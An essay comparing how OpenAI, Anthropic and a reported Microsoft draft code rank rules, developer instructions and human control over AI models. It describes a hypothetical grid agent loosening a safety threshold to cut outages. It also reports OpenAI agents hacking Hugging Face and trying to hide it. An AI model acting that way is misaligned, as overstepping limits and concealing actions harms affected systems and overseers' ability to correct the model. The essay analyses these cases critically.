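The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* handles conflicts through a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when conflicts arise, the model should put the "letter and spirit" of higher-authority instructions first. Considering the spirit resolves the sun cream case, since a shop that wants to clear stock does not intend to annoy customers who want umbrellas. It helps less with the customer who might borrow to buy the sponsored ticket, because both the letter and the spirit of the developer's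 rule favour the sponsor, and the developer outranks the user. The rules that protect that customer have to be OpenAI's own, which rank above the developer's. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) gives more weight to judgement. It grants that rules are more predictable, more transparent and harder to manipulate, but Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement because rules cannot anticipate every situation. Anthropic also worries that if it trained Claude to follow a rigid rule, such as recommending professional help in every emotional conversation even when this did not help the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. OpenAI's goblins make this worry plausible, since they show that a habit trained for one setting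 can spread to others.

Even so, Anthropic says Claude should generally follow a business's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, stated or not, and should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. The ban on discussing the weather would pass this test. Businesses may limit how Claude helps users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. This protects the airline's customer whatever the airline's rule is for, though it leaves open whether one overpriced suggestion is serious enough to count as working against the customer's basic interests.

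Microsoft's draft code of conduct, released in September 2026, puts the most weight on staying within the rules. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the company's models would have to treat any violation of the code as a failure and never resist correction or shutdown. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks and plans to use the code in training afterwards. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, told Reuters the matter was urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July and had at times tried to hide what they had done.

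The contrast with Anthropic is smaller than it first appears. When Claude meets an obstacle while working on a long task by itself, Anthropic wants it to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard does not apply, and to report that it cannot finish rather than bypass the safeguard. Both companies worry about a system that rationalizes ignoring a limit to complete its work.

That worry hardly applies to the sun cream case, because a chatbot that drops a promotion returns to its main goal and gains no new freedom to act. The grid agent that loosens a safety threshold to reduce outages also sets aside a rule that seems pointless in the case at hand, but it removes a check meant to guard against the agent's own mistakes. If Microsoft's principle covered every instruction in a system prompt, the shop's chatbot would have to leave the umbrella customer without a recommendation whenever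 "always list the slowest seller first" produced sun cream. When the principle is applied to safety limits, a task occasionally goes unfinished, which matters little if the alternative is a blackout.
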